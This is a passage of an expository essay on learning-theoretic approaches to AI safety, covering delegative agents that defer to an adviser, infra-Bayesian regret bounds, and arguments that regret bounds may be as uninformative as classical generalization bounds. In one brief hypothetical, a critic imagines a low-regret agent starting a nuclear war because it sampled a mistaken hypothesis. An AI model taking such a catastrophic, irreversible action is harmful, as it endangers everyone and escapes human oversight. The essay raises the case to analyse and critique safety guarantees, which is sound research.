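In the two-button example, the agent delegates the first step, the adviser presses the good button, and the regret is zero in both environments. In a longer problem, the agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and follows the plan that would be best if that hypothesis were true. When the plan calls for an action that the agent can't yet be confident is safe, it delegates. Because the adviser's actions must be safe, the agent gradually learns which actions it can take alone. Kosoy proves a regret bound for this agent when the numbers of hypotheses, states and actions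 are finite.

A bound of this kind can limit the probability of a catastrophe. Suppose the best policy earns 1 per step, and a catastrophe permanently cuts the reward to 0. An agent that causes a catastrophe in the first half of its run loses at least half of the reward the best policy would earn. If its expected regret is at most 0.01 per step, the probability of such an early catastrophe is at most 2%. The argument doesn't depend on how the agent works inside, but it does require the reward to drop in every outcome people would call catastrophic.

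The guarantee also depends on the adviser being as reliable as the theorem assumes. A sensible person who makes safe choices alone may stop making them once the agent has changed the situation. If the agent is halfway through building a nuclear reactor and hands over control, an adviser who doesn't understand reactors may well do something dangerous. Kosoy has suggested that the adviser keep a diary of their reasoning, which the agent would learn to keep as well. A careful adviser wouldn't build a reactor without a written explanation of how it works, so an agent that imitates the adviser wouldn't either. But this amounts to asking the agent to explain its plans in terms that people can check, which is a hard problem that the theorem doesn't solve.

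### Worlds outside the hypothesis class

Delegation doesn't remove the need to assume realizability, which is unrealistic for an agent that can't simulate the whole world. Appel and Kosoy (2025) point out in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* that describing the physical world exactly as a Markov decision process would take an astronomical number of states. Even AIXI, which has unlimited computing power, has this problem. Its class contains only computable environments, and AIXI isn't computable, so a world containing a second AIXI is outside the class.

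Even in small worlds, other agents can make the assumptions behind a regret bound false. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) describes two players, Alice and Bob, who each assume that the other's strategy belongs to some class. Each wants low regret against every strategy in that class, but the strategy that achieves this may be too complicated to belong to the class. If Alice plays such a strategy, Bob's assumption about her is false. Researchers have made some progress by giving the players access to a special kind of oracle, but finding a natural class that contains the strategy needed to get low regret against it is still an open problem.

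Supervised learning avoids this problem because the finite-class bound holds even if the class contains no good predictor. Researchers have tried to drop realizability for agents too, by comparing the agent with the best policy in a given class, but Kosoy and Pathak note that this usually takes an infeasible amount of data in reinforcement learning. Appel and Kosoy report that in some environments with an adversary, an agent that tries to match the best choice in hindsight must have regret that grows exponentially with episode length. So agents need either a realizable class or a less demanding comparison. Infra-Bayesianism weakens both the realizability assumption and the standard of comparison.

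### Regret against a worst case

An infra-Bayesian hypothesis describes only part of the environment. It assigns each action a credal set, a closed convex set of probability distributions, without specifying which distribution in the set the outcome will come from. Appel and Kosoy give the example of a household robot. The robot can describe its own movements fairly well with fixed probabilities, but the people around it may react to what it did yesterday, so it can give only a range of possibilities for their behavior. Such a hypothesis can be true even if the robot could never simulate the people.

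The agent values an action by its worst case, the lowest expected reward over the credal set. Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, motivates this with a classic experiment. People will usually pay more to bet on the colour of a ball drawn from an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than from an urn with an unknown mixture, whichever colour they bet on. No single prior explains this, because the expected values of two bets that pay \$100, one on red and one on black, add up to \$100 for either urn, so the bets on the unknown urn can't both be worth less than \$50. But if the probability of red in the unknown urn can be anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6, each bet on that urn has a worst-case value of \$40, compared with \$50 for the known urn.

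To define regret, let a hypothesis $H$ assign a credal set $H(x)$ to each arm $x$, and let $r(x,y)$ be the reward when arm $x$ produces outcome $y$. The infra-Bayesian regret of a policy $\varphi$ over $N$ rounds is

$$R_N(\varphi,H)=N\,\max_x\min_{\zeta\in H(x)}\mathbb E_{y\sim\zeta}[r(x,y)]\;-\;\min_{\nu}\,\mathbb E_{\varphi,\nu}\Big[\sum_{n=1}^{N}r(x_n,y_n)\Big].$$

The first term is the reward someone who knew $H$ could guarantee. The second is the reward the policy earns against the least helpful behaviour $\nu$ that $H$ allows. In each round, the distribution under $\nu$ can be any member of the chosen arm's credal set, and it can depend on everything that has happened so far.

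Suppose arm 1 gives a reward of 1 with a probability known only to lie between 0.4 and 0.9, and arm 2 gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5. Their worst-case average rewards are 0.4 and 0.5, so the benchmark is 0.5 per round. An agent that always pulls arm 2 meets this benchmark, so its infra-Bayesian regret is zero, even if arm 1's true probability is 0.9. Ordinary regret compares the agent with the best arm in the actual environment, so in that case it is 0.4 per round, or 4,000 over 10,000 rounds. An agent that always pulls arm 1 could average as little as 0.4 per round, so its infra-Bayesian regret over 10,000 rounds is 1,000, whatever arm 1's true probability is.

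The strength of the guarantee depends on which other hypotheses are in the class. Suppose the class also contains the hypothesis that arm 1 gives a reward between 0.8 and 0.9. If arm 1 always gives 0.9, both hypotheses are true. Low regret on the narrower one requires a reward of about 0.8 per round, so an agent that never tries arm 1 no longer meets the guarantee. Appel and Kosoy write that an agent with low regret on every hypothesis in the class also exploits environments that are better than the worst case. But if the only true hypothesis allows any reward on any arm, the benchmark is zero and every policy has zero regret.

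An agent that acts over time also has to update its credal sets. If it applied Bayes' rule to each distribution and then took the worst case again, a different distribution might become the worst, and the agent could abandon a plan it had initially judged best. Infra-Bayesianism prevents this by attaching two numbers to each distribution. One is a weight based on the probability of the observations under that distribution, and the other is the expected reward, under the same distribution, from histories that the observations have ruled out. When the set contains only one distribution, the procedure reduces to ordinary Bayesian updating.

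### The bandit theorem and its assumptions

With finitely many arms, Exp3, a standard and efficient algorithm for bandits whose rewards an adversary controls, already achieves low infra-Bayesian regret. Its total reward is nearly as high as the best single arm's would have been. Under a true hypothesis, the arm with the best worst case has an expected reward of at least the benchmark in every round. Over $N$ rounds with $k$ arms, Exp3 therefore falls short of the benchmark by at most an amount of order $\sqrt{kN}$, ignoring logarithms. The new theorems are for problems with too many arms to try one by one.

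Kosoy illustrates such a problem with traffic lights. An arm is a setting of all the light durations in a city, and the reward is minus the time drivers spend waiting. Residents of one neighbourhood make a fixed number of trips on average, but nobody can predict how they will divide those trips between the beach and the cinema, and their choice may even depend on the lights. A hypothesis specifies the average number of trips but not the split.

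Her theorem has four main assumptions. The credal sets restrict only the average outcome. The restrictions are linear equations. The reward is a convex function of the outcome and doesn't change too steeply. A finite list of unknown numbers $\theta$ identifies each hypothesis, and the average outcome $\bar y$ of arm $x$ satisfies $F(x,\theta,\bar y)=0$, where $F$ is linear in $\theta$ and linear in $\bar y$.

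These assumptions exclude the arm that pays between 0.4 and 0.9, because its hypothesis is an inequality. When the agent sees only the reward, an equation must either fix the average payoff exactly or leave it unconstrained. Kosoy found that hypotheses stated as inequalities often lead to poor regret bounds. The theorem applies to richer feedback, such as the number of trips along each road.

The algorithm, imprecise UCB, keeps a set of hypotheses that fit the data so far. It picks the one with the highest worst-case value and repeatedly plays the best arm for that hypothesis. If the rewards match what the hypothesis guarantees, the agent incurs no regret. If they fall short, the average outcome must violate the hypothesis's equations. Once the agent has enough data to be sure of this, it discards the hypotheses that don't fit and picks again.

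The regret is at most of order

$$R\,S^{-1}D_Z^{2}\,D_W^{5/6}\sqrt N,$$

ignoring logarithms and a term that doesn't grow with $N$. Here $D_Z$ is the number of unknown parameters, $D_W$ is the number of independent equations, $R$ measures the size of the parameters, and $S$ is close to 0 when the equations only graze the edge of the set of possible outcomes. The number of arms doesn't appear at all. Kosoy left the computational cost of the algorithm open, and she reported no experiments.

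### From bandits to episodes

Appel and Kosoy extend the theory to any problem in which an agent repeatedly makes a decision and sees an outcome. This includes episodic reinforcement learning, where the decision is a complete policy for the next episode and the outcome is everything that happens in it.

Their algorithm separates forecasting from deciding. It forecasts with a kind of prediction market, in which each hypothesis has a bettor with some initial wealth. A bettor whose hypothesis is true makes money whenever the market's forecast strays outside the credal set. The market sets its forecasts so that total wealth never changes. A bettor who starts with a share of $1/(2|H|)$ can therefore grow by a factor of at most $2|H|$, which limits the total error of the forecasts, with probability at least $1-\delta$, to

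$$\beta=\ln\frac{2|H|}{\delta}.$$

With 1,000 hypotheses and $\delta=0.01$, the total is about 12.2, however many rounds there are. As in the Bayesian mixture, the total depends on the number of hypotheses only through its logarithm.

A forecast can be consistent with a true hypothesis and still overstate the reward. Suppose the hypothesis says that an arm pays at least 0.7, the arm pays 0.8, and the market keeps forecasting 0.9. To limit such errors, the market includes a pessimist who profits from forecasts that are too high. This keeps the total overstatement $\alpha$ to about $\sqrt T$ over $T$ rounds.

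To make a decision, the agent weighs reward against information. The decision-estimation coefficient, $\mathrm{dec}(\varepsilon)$, measures how much reward per round the agent can lose to hypotheses that its forecasts match to within $\varepsilon$. The regret is then at most

$$2T\,\mathrm{dec}(\varepsilon)+\alpha+2T\delta,\qquad \varepsilon=\sqrt{\beta/T}.$$

If the coefficient shrinks in proportion to $\varepsilon$, the first term is of order $T\sqrt{\beta/T}=\sqrt{\beta T}$, and setting $\delta=1/\sqrt T$ keeps the last term at the same rate in $T$. If the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every power of $\varepsilon$, no algorithm can keep regret below $T^a$ for any exponent $a<1$.

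The new bound replaces $D_Z^2$ with $D_Z$ for the linear bandits of the 2024 theorem. For episodes of length $\ell$ with $S$ states and $A$ actions, the new bound is of order $\ell\sqrt{S^3AT}$ over $T$ episodes, whereas the best earlier bound grew like $T^{2/3}$. Each episode starts afresh, so a trap can ruin at most the rest of one episode. Appel and Kosoy state that their algorithm for episodes is not computationally efficient, and they give proofs but no experiments.

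### The limits of efficient learning

An inefficient algorithm can show what is possible in principle, but no one can use it on a problem of realistic size. Kosoy and Pathak give the first of these learners that provably runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time is at most a fixed power of the number of rounds $T$ and the size of the problem's description. Ignoring logarithms, their regret bound grows like $\sqrt T$, and no algorithm can guarantee slower growth.

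The result covers linear bandits in which both the arms and the outcomes form a ball. The learner keeps an ellipsoid that summarizes which combinations of arm and average outcome it has seen. It then gives each arm the score

$$U(x)=\min_y\,\big[r(x,y)+\lambda\,p(x,y)\big],$$

where $p(x,y)$ is large if the outcome would be surprising given the data so far. The learner thus assumes a bad outcome, but treats a surprising one as less bad because it would learn something from it. It plays the arm with the highest score until the average outcome is surprising enough, and then it enlarges the ellipsoid.

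Every enlargement adds a substantial amount of volume, so there are only about $\log T$ of them. The rounds leading up to each enlargement add about $\lambda$ to the regret in total, and every round adds about $1/\lambda$ more. The total is roughly $\lambda\log T+T/\lambda$, and setting $\lambda=\sqrt T$ gives the stated rate. A simpler version that always plays an arm for a fixed number of rounds has a rate of $T^{2/3}$. Over a million rounds, the two rates are 1,000 and 10,000, ignoring constants.

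Small changes to the problem make efficient learning impossible, unless every NP-hard problem has an efficient solution. Two such changes are replacing the ball of outcomes with a simplex, the shape formed by all probability distributions over a finite list of outcomes, and letting the arms form a general polytope. In both cases, finding the best arm is hard even when the true hypothesis is known. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a problem in which finding the best arm is easy when the true hypothesis is known, but learning is still hard. NP-hardness is about the worst problems in a family, so faster methods may exist for typical ones, but the theorem doesn't provide them. Kosoy and Pathak report no experiments with their learner.

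### An infra-Bayesian agent in simulation

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) tested what they say is the first infra-Bayesian agent anyone has run. They used two-armed bandits and a few small decision problems. The agent is much simpler than the ones in these theorems. It updates its beliefs by the infra-Bayesian rule and then picks the policy with the best worst case. It doesn't use imprecise UCB or the prediction market, so the regret bounds above don't apply to it.

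One test closely resembles the two-arm example. Arm 1 paid with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and arm 2 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and both probabilities could change from round to round. The agent always pulled arm 2, which guarantees an expected payoff of at least 0.4 per round, and it would have done so even if arm 1 had paid more every time. Bayesian agents that were certain of one pair of probabilities could do worse. But as Aryal and colleagues acknowledge, a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also have chosen arm 2.

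In another test, the agent could learn which of two arms gave a reward with probability 0.7 and which with probability 0.3. In "risky" worlds, the better arm also had a small chance of giving a reward of −1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent did not assign a probability to the world being risky and instead prepared for the worse case. The table shows some of the results. Regret is measured in the ordinary way, against the best policy for the actual world.

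| Share of worlds that were risky | Agent | Median regret | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 99% | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 0.4 | 1.5% |

Caution protected the agent where the Bayesian's prior was badly wrong, but increased its regret where the world was mostly safe. An agent that pulls the worse arm 99 times has a regret of 39.6. The experiment doesn't test the main reason for infra-Bayesianism, which is to handle worlds outside the agent's hypothesis class. Both kinds of world were among the Bayesian agent's hypotheses, so its problem was a bad prior. Aryal and colleagues note that their agent's regret bounds are still linear, and that extending the method to large hypothesis classes and function approximation, which includes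 neural networks, remains an open problem.

### The agenda in 2026

In 2023, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* listed extending the bandit theorem to reinforcement learning as an open problem, along with determining how much computation learning takes in that setting. Appel and Kosoy have since handled the episodic case for small environments, and Kosoy and Pathak have found one efficient special case. Nobody has yet found an efficient learner for the episodic case that achieves the same $\sqrt T$ rate while observing only its own actions and their results.

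The theorems also deal with traps and nonrealizability separately, although an agent in the real world faces both at once. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* allows traps but requires the true environment to be in the class. The infra-Bayesian theorems weaken that requirement, but they cover only bandit and episodic settings, where no mistake is permanent.

The recent theorems also don't supply the prior Kosoy wants, which would favour simple hypotheses, be rich enough to describe the real world, and still let an agent plan and learn efficiently. She thinks deep learning may already use something like it. Physicalist Superimitation, her proposal for an agent that would learn its user's values and act on them, was still a hypothesis in 2023.

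The theoretical work comes from a small group around Kosoy's Computational Rational Agents Laboratory. The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency and the funder Coefficient Giving paid for the 2026 paper. Kosoy and Pathak report that they proved the hardness results and the $T^{2/3}$ bound mostly themselves, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, working from their notes, improved the bound to $\sqrt T$. In 2023 Kosoy was fairly optimistic that the agenda would lead to a solution to alignment, but she was much less sure that it would do so in time, and she wrote that most of the work remained to be done.

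## The case that regret bounds share the weakness

Nobody has run Kosoy's agents on a problem of realistic size, so no experiment has shown regret bounds to be uninformative, as experiments with random labels did for the classical generalization bounds. The case against regret bounds is an argument by analogy that the two kinds of theorem rest on similar premises, so we would learn as little about a real agent from a proof of low regret as we did about a real network from the VC bound. No one seems to have published the whole argument, though several people have made parts of it, usually for other purposes.

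The bluntest criticism comes from Jesse Hoogland, who works on singular learning theory, an account of generalization that borrows from statistical physics. In *The shallow reality of 'deep learning theory'* (Hoogland, 2023), he complained that classical theorists compete to improve vacuous bounds that have no bearing on any system people care about. In the same series of posts, he traced the trouble to worst-case analysis, in which a network that has memorized noise sets the bound for the whole class. He also suspected a social motive, since it is much easier to see who has the better bound than who has the better explanation. He later called one post in the series outdated and too provocative, but he thought the one on generalization had held up.

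Hoogland criticized the theory of supervised learning, so applying his criticism to regret bounds is a further step. He also wants better theory rather than less of it. In his talk *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, Hoogland (2025) compared AI to the steam engine, which engineers had to understand scientifically to prevent disasters.

Some critics of theoretical alignment work reach the same conclusion more directly. They argue that proofs have contributed little to making neural networks capable, so proofs will probably contribute little to making them safe. This argument is weak on its own. Engineers could improve capabilities by trial and error because the errors were tolerable, but errors in safety may not be.

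### The premises side by side

UCRL2 is a standard algorithm for an agent in an unknown Markov decision process, and its regret bound has the rare virtue of an explicit constant. Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, proved that with probability at least $1-\delta$ its regret over $T$ steps is at most

$$34\,DS\sqrt{AT\ln(T/\delta)},$$

in an environment with $S$ states and $A$ actions. The diameter $D$ is here the average travel time between the two states that are furthest apart.

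Like the VC bound, this one holds for every member of a class, here all environments with the same $S$, $A$ and $D$. It doesn't depend on where the rewards are. In one maze, each step towards the exit might give a slightly larger reward than the last. A second maze might have the same layout but give a reward only in one obscure corner. The first maze is far easier to learn, but the bound is the same for both. The VC bound failed in the same way, because it has the same value for true labels and random labels.

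Theorists also tend to pick classes they can prove something about. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy lists the priors for which an efficient agent can come close to Bayes-optimal, such as those over environments with few states, and finds that they exclude traps, usually lack any form of Occam's razor and are too limited to describe the real world. This problem is worse for agents than for image classifiers, because the finite-class bound was at least true of the small Inception network, whereas a regret bound for small environments without traps may not apply to an agent in the world.

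The finite diameter shows how much a regret bound can depend on such an assumption. Suppose an agent can earn 0.5 per step where it is, or 1 per step in another state that it reaches with probability $\varepsilon$ on each attempt. The diameter is then $1/\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is zero, the other state is unreachable and the agent should stop trying, but no number of failed attempts can distinguish zero from a very small probability. *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2018) uses an example like this to show that an agent with no prior knowledge can't both learn efficiently when the state is reachable and keep its regret logarithmic when it isn't. The algorithm in that paper has regret of order $\sqrt T$ over $T$ steps when the diameter is infinite. For a million steps, ignoring constants, that is 1,000, compared with about 14 for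 logarithmic regret.

The two kinds of theorem differ most in which algorithms they cover. Uniform convergence covers any method of choosing a predictor from the class, including gradient descent, whereas a regret bound covers one algorithm. UCRL2, for example, considers every environment consistent with its data and plans for the one that would allow the highest average reward. People who train agents at scale rarely do anything like this. PPO, a popular method, adjusts a neural network by gradient descent and explores by acting partly at random. *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) observes that theorists mostly analyse strategic exploration, while practitioners mostly use random exploration, which takes exponentially long in the worst case. So even a perfect bound for UCRL2 would not apply to PPO. Kosoy would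 answer that people should build the agents that the theorems cover.

If such an agent contained a neural network, however, its regret bound would have to account for how the network generalizes. The bound would then face the same problem as generalization bounds for classifiers, as well as difficulties that classifiers don't raise. Laidlaw and colleagues limited their study to deterministic environments partly to avoid the problem of generalization, because nobody understands it well even in supervised learning.

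Finally, hardly anyone computes the constants in regret bounds. Most regret theorems give only a rate, such as the order $\sqrt T$ in the infra-Bayesian ones. Even when the constant is explicit, computing the bound requires knowing $S$ and $D$. Laidlaw and colleagues found that nobody knew the number of states for many standard benchmark games, so they had to write a program to enumerate them. Some games had more than 100 million states.

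### What a standard bound guarantees in numbers

Consider a small environment with 20 states, 4 actions and a diameter of 10, and let $\delta$ be 0.05. The UCRL2 bound is vacuous as long as it exceeds $T$. Setting the two equal gives

$$T=34^2D^2S^2A\,\ln(T/\delta)=184{,}960{,}000\,\ln(20T),$$

and the solution is about 4.7 billion steps. Until then, the theorem is compatible with an agent that earns nothing at all. At one step per second the wait is 148 years. To guarantee an average loss of at most 0.1 per step takes about 560 billion steps.

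The environment has only 80 state-action pairs. An agent that knew how to reach each state could try every pair a thousand times in under a million steps, even if reaching the right state took ten steps each time, so we wouldn't expect a sensible learner to need billions.

Twenty states is also very few. Kosoy points out that if a model of the world consists of $n$ objects that can each be in $m$ states, the whole has $m^n$ states. Suppose the objects are switches that are either on or off, and keep the 4 actions and the diameter of 10:

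| Switches | States | Steps until the UCRL2 bound stops being vacuous |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 12 billion |
| 10 | 1,024 | 16 trillion |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 24 billion billion |

Each extra switch doubles the number of states, which multiplies the wait by slightly more than four. The diameter must also eventually exceed 10 as switches are added, because Jaksch and colleagues show that it is at least $\log_A S-3$. Kosoy concludes that any realistic algorithm has to exploit structure in its environment, such as the fact that most switches don't affect each other. The UCRL2 bound doesn't use such structure.

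Some of the upper bound's size comes from slack in the proof. Jaksch and colleagues also give a constant for the lower bound on worst-case regret, making it $0.015\sqrt{DSAT}$. Their theorem requires at least ten actions and a somewhat larger diameter, so this example uses 20 states, 10 actions and a diameter of 30. The upper bound for UCRL2 then stops being vacuous at about 119 billion steps. At that point the lower bound is about 400,000, smaller by a factor of nearly 300,000. The two constants account for a factor of about 2,300 of that gap, the different dependence on $D$ and $S$ for 24, and the logarithm for the remaining 5. The true worst-case regret lies somewhere between the two bounds.

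Later work has narrowed the range, at least on paper. *Improved Analysis of UCRL2 with Empirical Bernstein Inequality* (Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric, 2020) lowers the regret bound for a variant of UCRL2 to order $\sqrt{D\Gamma SAT}$, where $\Gamma$ is the largest number of states that one action can lead to. If $\Gamma$ were 2 in the first example and the constant were still 34, the wait would fall from 4.7 billion steps to about 38 million.

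But a better rate can come with a worse guarantee. *Regret Minimization for Reinforcement Learning by Evaluating the Optimal Bias Function* (2019) achieves the best possible rate, $\sqrt{DSAT}$ up to logarithms, with a constant of 491. In the first example, this bound would be vacuous until about 8 billion steps, which is later than the older UCRL2 bound. The theorem also holds only once

$$T\ge 2\,\big(136\,D^3S\sqrt{A\kappa}\big)^8,$$

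where $\kappa$ is a logarithmic term. For 20 states, 4 actions and a diameter of 10, that is about $10^{63}$ steps. The universe is about $4\times10^{17}$ seconds old. This is a respectable theorem, and it settles a question about rates that theorists had worked on for years. It just has nothing to do with how any agent will perform.

The algorithms perform much better than their guarantees, and they can improve without changing the rate at which their regret bounds grow. *Tightening Exploration in Upper Confidence Reinforcement Learning* (2020) introduces UCRL3, whose bound scales much like that of the best earlier variant of UCRL2. But UCRL3's burn-in phase, the early period of high regret before learning improves performance, is an order of magnitude shorter than UCRL2's.

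### The password environment

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* has an example which shows that better proofs can't fix the problem, because slack is only part of it. An agent types one bit per step at a terminal, and the state is the string it has typed so far. If the first $n$ bits match a secret password, the agent gets a reward of 1 per step for as long as it chooses to stay. If they don't match, the screen clears and the agent starts again. Every other state gives zero reward.

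This environment has no traps, since a wrong guess wastes only the time it took to type. It is also simple by the usual standards. Describing it takes only the short rules and the $n$ bits of the password, and its diameter is of order $n$ because the agent can always finish the current string and type another. One might therefore hope for a regret bound that depends on the description length $K$ and the diameter $D$, but not on the number of states. Something like $\sqrt{KDT}$ would be natural, since $K$ measures how much the agent has to learn, and regret in bandit problems scales with the square root of that amount.

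For a 20-bit password, $K$ is about 20 (ignoring the rules) and $D$ is 39. After a million steps, the hoped-for bound is about 28,000. By then the agent has had time to try 50,000 of the 1,048,576 possible passwords, so there is a 95% chance it has never seen a reward. Its regret, averaged over all passwords, is about 976,000. No algorithm could have done better on average, so a more careful proof can't establish the hoped-for bound. The agent needs on the order of $2^n$ guesses, and each extra bit doubles that number while $K$ and $D$ grow by only one or two.

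The terminal has about a million states, and UCRL2's bound is vacuous until about $2\times10^{20}$ steps. An agent that tried the passwords in order would need about 10 million steps on average. The comparison is a little unfair because UCRL2 isn't given the information that the task involves a password, but even so, most of the bound is slack. Without that slack, the number of steps needed is still exponential in the length of the password.

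As with traps, Kosoy blames the guarantee rather than the agent. That is right as far as it goes, but the theory is still left with a weak guarantee. Any class that contains all simple environments includes password terminals, so a uniform guarantee for the class has to be weak enough to hold for them. An agent learning to cook gets hints all the time, because a slightly burnt meal is better than a very burnt one, yet its guarantee is no better than the one for the terminal. Getting a better guarantee requires stating what distinguishes kitchens from password terminals and adding it to the theorem as an assumption.

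### Whether an optimal bound can be uninformative

A bound is minimax-optimal if no algorithm has a better worst case over the class of environments. Proving this settles the mathematical question, and researchers often stop there, but they can prove it while knowing almost nothing about the environments people care about.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove an extreme case of this. In deterministic environments with $A$ actions and episodes of $\ell$ steps, some algorithm has at least an even chance of finding an optimal policy within $\ell\lceil A^\ell/2\rceil$ steps. For every algorithm, there is also an environment in which it needs at least $\ell(\lceil A^\ell/2\rceil-1)$ steps. The two bounds differ by a single episode, so the upper bound is nearly tight. With 3 actions and episodes of 10 steps, the upper bound is 295,250 steps. With 18 actions and episodes of 200 steps, it is about $10^{253}$.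 The worst case is again a password environment, where only one sequence of actions leads to a reward.

They then collected 155 deterministic environments from Atari games and other common benchmarks, with between 3 and 18 actions and episodes of 10 to 200 steps. PPO found an optimal policy within 5 million steps in 95 of them. Worst-case theory doesn't predict this, and several bounds that take more of the environment into account correlated poorly with where PPO succeeded and failed. None of those bounds depends on both the rewards and the agent's starting policy, so they can't explain why it helps to add rewards for partial progress or to start from a policy trained on human play.

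A different property did separate the easy environments from the hard ones. Suppose we score each action by how well an agent would do if it took that action and then played at random. In 104 of the 155 environments, always taking the highest-scoring action is optimal. PPO solved 80 of those 104, but only 15 of the other 51. Laidlaw and colleagues built on this result to define the effective horizon, which is roughly how many steps an agent has to look ahead before it can identify the best action from random play. Bounds based on the effective horizon tracked PPO's performance more closely than the earlier bounds did.

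So a minimax-optimal bound can be uninformative about the environments we meet, for much the same reason that the VC bound was uninformative about photographs. Learning was possible because of a relation between actions and rewards that wasn't part of the definition of the class. The result also shows that a more specific theory can do better. However, the effective-horizon bounds are proved for a simple planning algorithm, not for PPO, and games designed for people to play may contain more hints than the real world does.

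### Actions that nobody can test

Tests on held-out images showed that the classical bounds failed for deep networks, and let people keep using the networks despite that failure. There is no comparable test for an agent that might do something irreversible, at least for the action that matters most.

To be 95% confident that an agent has less than a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe in a given run, we need about 3 million independent test runs without a catastrophe. The runs have to resemble real use, but a failure in them must do no real damage. These requirements conflict, because the differences from the world that make a simulation safe also make it less like real use. *Learning Theory*, part of a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, warns that a model can do well on the loss it was trained on and still act unsafely in a different setting, for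 example when its inputs change or human oversight fails. Ordinary errors are less of a problem because people can count and correct them, as they do with classifiers.

Most regret theorems don't solve this problem, because they assume there are no catastrophes. If the diameter is 10, the agent can recover from any mistake in about ten steps, so no single mistake loses much more than 10 units of reward. Low regret then means that the agent makes few serious mistakes while learning. A guarantee that allows a few mistakes is useless where one mistake is irreversible.

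One critic illustrated this point in an exchange with Kosoy about the agenda. Some low-regret agents, including the delegating agent, randomly choose a hypothesis to act on. If such an agent gives a 5% probability to the hypothesis that a nuclear war would do good in the long run, it has a 5% chance of starting one each time it chooses a hypothesis. Kosoy replied that the agent would presumably discard that hypothesis first, and that this might be possible to formalize. Her delegating agent would also consult its adviser before acting. The critic still doubted that anything with an asymptotic guarantee could be useful and also avoid very bad outcomes, and suggested that such guarantees suit bounded problems but not steering a civilization.

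The lack of a test is also Kosoy's best reason for wanting theorems. If people get only one attempt, they can't rely on trial and error, so a proof is worth more than it would be for an image classifier. But a mistaken proof also does more harm, because no test set will reveal the mistake.

### Confidence in the wrong theorem

Vacuous accuracy bounds did no harm, because nobody decided to deploy a network based on its VC dimension. The small Inception network classified most photographs correctly whether the bound on its generalization gap was 0.2 or 19. A vacuous regret bound is also harmless if someone calculates its value. The danger is that people will cite a regret theorem without calculating the bound, or apply it where its assumptions are false.

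The first mistake is easy to make when a bound is stated as a rate. "Regret of order $\sqrt T$" sounds like a guarantee that the agent will learn, but the theorem with the constant of 491 guarantees this only after $10^{63}$ steps. The second mistake is more serious, because the number can look excellent. Someone could cite a figure like the delegation theorem's 2% limit on early catastrophes in a safety case. If the adviser then overlooks a trap, the real probability could be anything, and people would have relied on the figure to take a risk they might otherwise have refused.

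Kosoy acknowledges this. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* warns that checking a proof's assumptions may take knowledge from physics, cognitive science or evolutionary biology. Her critic objected to people then concluding that an algorithm proven to work in a favourable class of environments is safe to run in the real world. The harm is hypothetical so far, since there is no report of anyone deploying an agent on the basis of such a theorem.

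## The defence that the theorems specify what to build

Kosoy treats a regret bound as a condition that a safe AI should meet, so her case doesn't depend on any existing AI system having a useful one. She thinks people can mostly work on specifying that condition independently of finding an algorithm that meets it or proving that an existing one does. If she is right, the enormous waiting times for UCRL2 count against that algorithm and its proof, but not against the condition itself.

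### A condition and the algorithms that meet it

In March 2021, Kosoy proposed the Hippocratic principle, under which an AI that helps someone with a task must not make failure more likely than it would have been without the AI. Suppose the AI and a researcher share a keyboard, and either can type at each step. The researcher keeps reporting how likely she is to succeed or fail within the next hour, day or month if the AI leaves her alone. By watching her, the AI learns to predict what she would do next and how she would later judge the result.

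Suppose 1% of the things she might do in the next hour would ruin the project. If she is prone to misjudge ruinous plans, an AI that searched freely for the plan with the best predicted rating might pick a ruinous one every time. Instead, the AI draws five samples from its forecast of what she would do and picks the best. The chance that at least one of the five is ruinous is at most 5%. If one plan in five makes real progress, the chance that the samples include such a plan is $1-0.8^5$, or 67%, compared with a 20% chance that she picks one working alone. The AI takes over for the hour only if it can show that, despite the added risk, doing so raises her chance of eventual success. The argument requires her estimates of short-term risk to be well calibrated and the AI's forecasts to be accurate to within a known margin.

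It leaves open how the AI learns to make such forecasts. Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who studies brain-like AI, thought that Kosoy's AI would need a prior over every possible way of conceptualizing the world and would have to find the right one by elimination. Kosoy replied that he was confusing an algorithm with a condition that algorithms can satisfy. An algorithm can learn a hypothesis without storing a list that contains it, for example by adding detail to a rough one. She considers how to do this efficiently a question for a different field.

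Her recent papers follow this division. Appel and Kosoy expressly set computational efficiency aside, and Kosoy and Pathak took it up a year later. Their hardness results were discouraging, but nobody had to build an agent to discover them.

The division doesn't protect regret bounds from every criticism. UCRL2's slack is a fault in the second task, and a vacuous bound leaves that task undone. In the password environment, the fault is in the condition, because no algorithm can meet the hoped-for bound. Kosoy responds to such results by changing the condition, as she did when she added an adviser to deal with traps.

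Classical learning theorists could have offered the same defence. Vinayak Pathak, a learning theorist, describes PAC learning ("probably approximately correct") as a precise statement of a problem. A learner must, with high probability, find a predictor close to the best in its class, whatever the distribution of the data. Choosing the predictor with the lowest training error is one way to solve this problem. According to Pathak, the theory made useful predictions about practical methods until neural networks worked even where PAC learning is provably impossible. He concludes that theorists need a better definition of learning.

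So a specification can be precise and have an elegant solution, yet fail to pick out the systems that people end up using. This is less of a problem for Kosoy than for the classical theorists, who wanted to explain why networks work. Her condition only has to be sufficient for safety, so many useful systems can fail it as long as some system we have the resources to build meets it.

### What a theory is for

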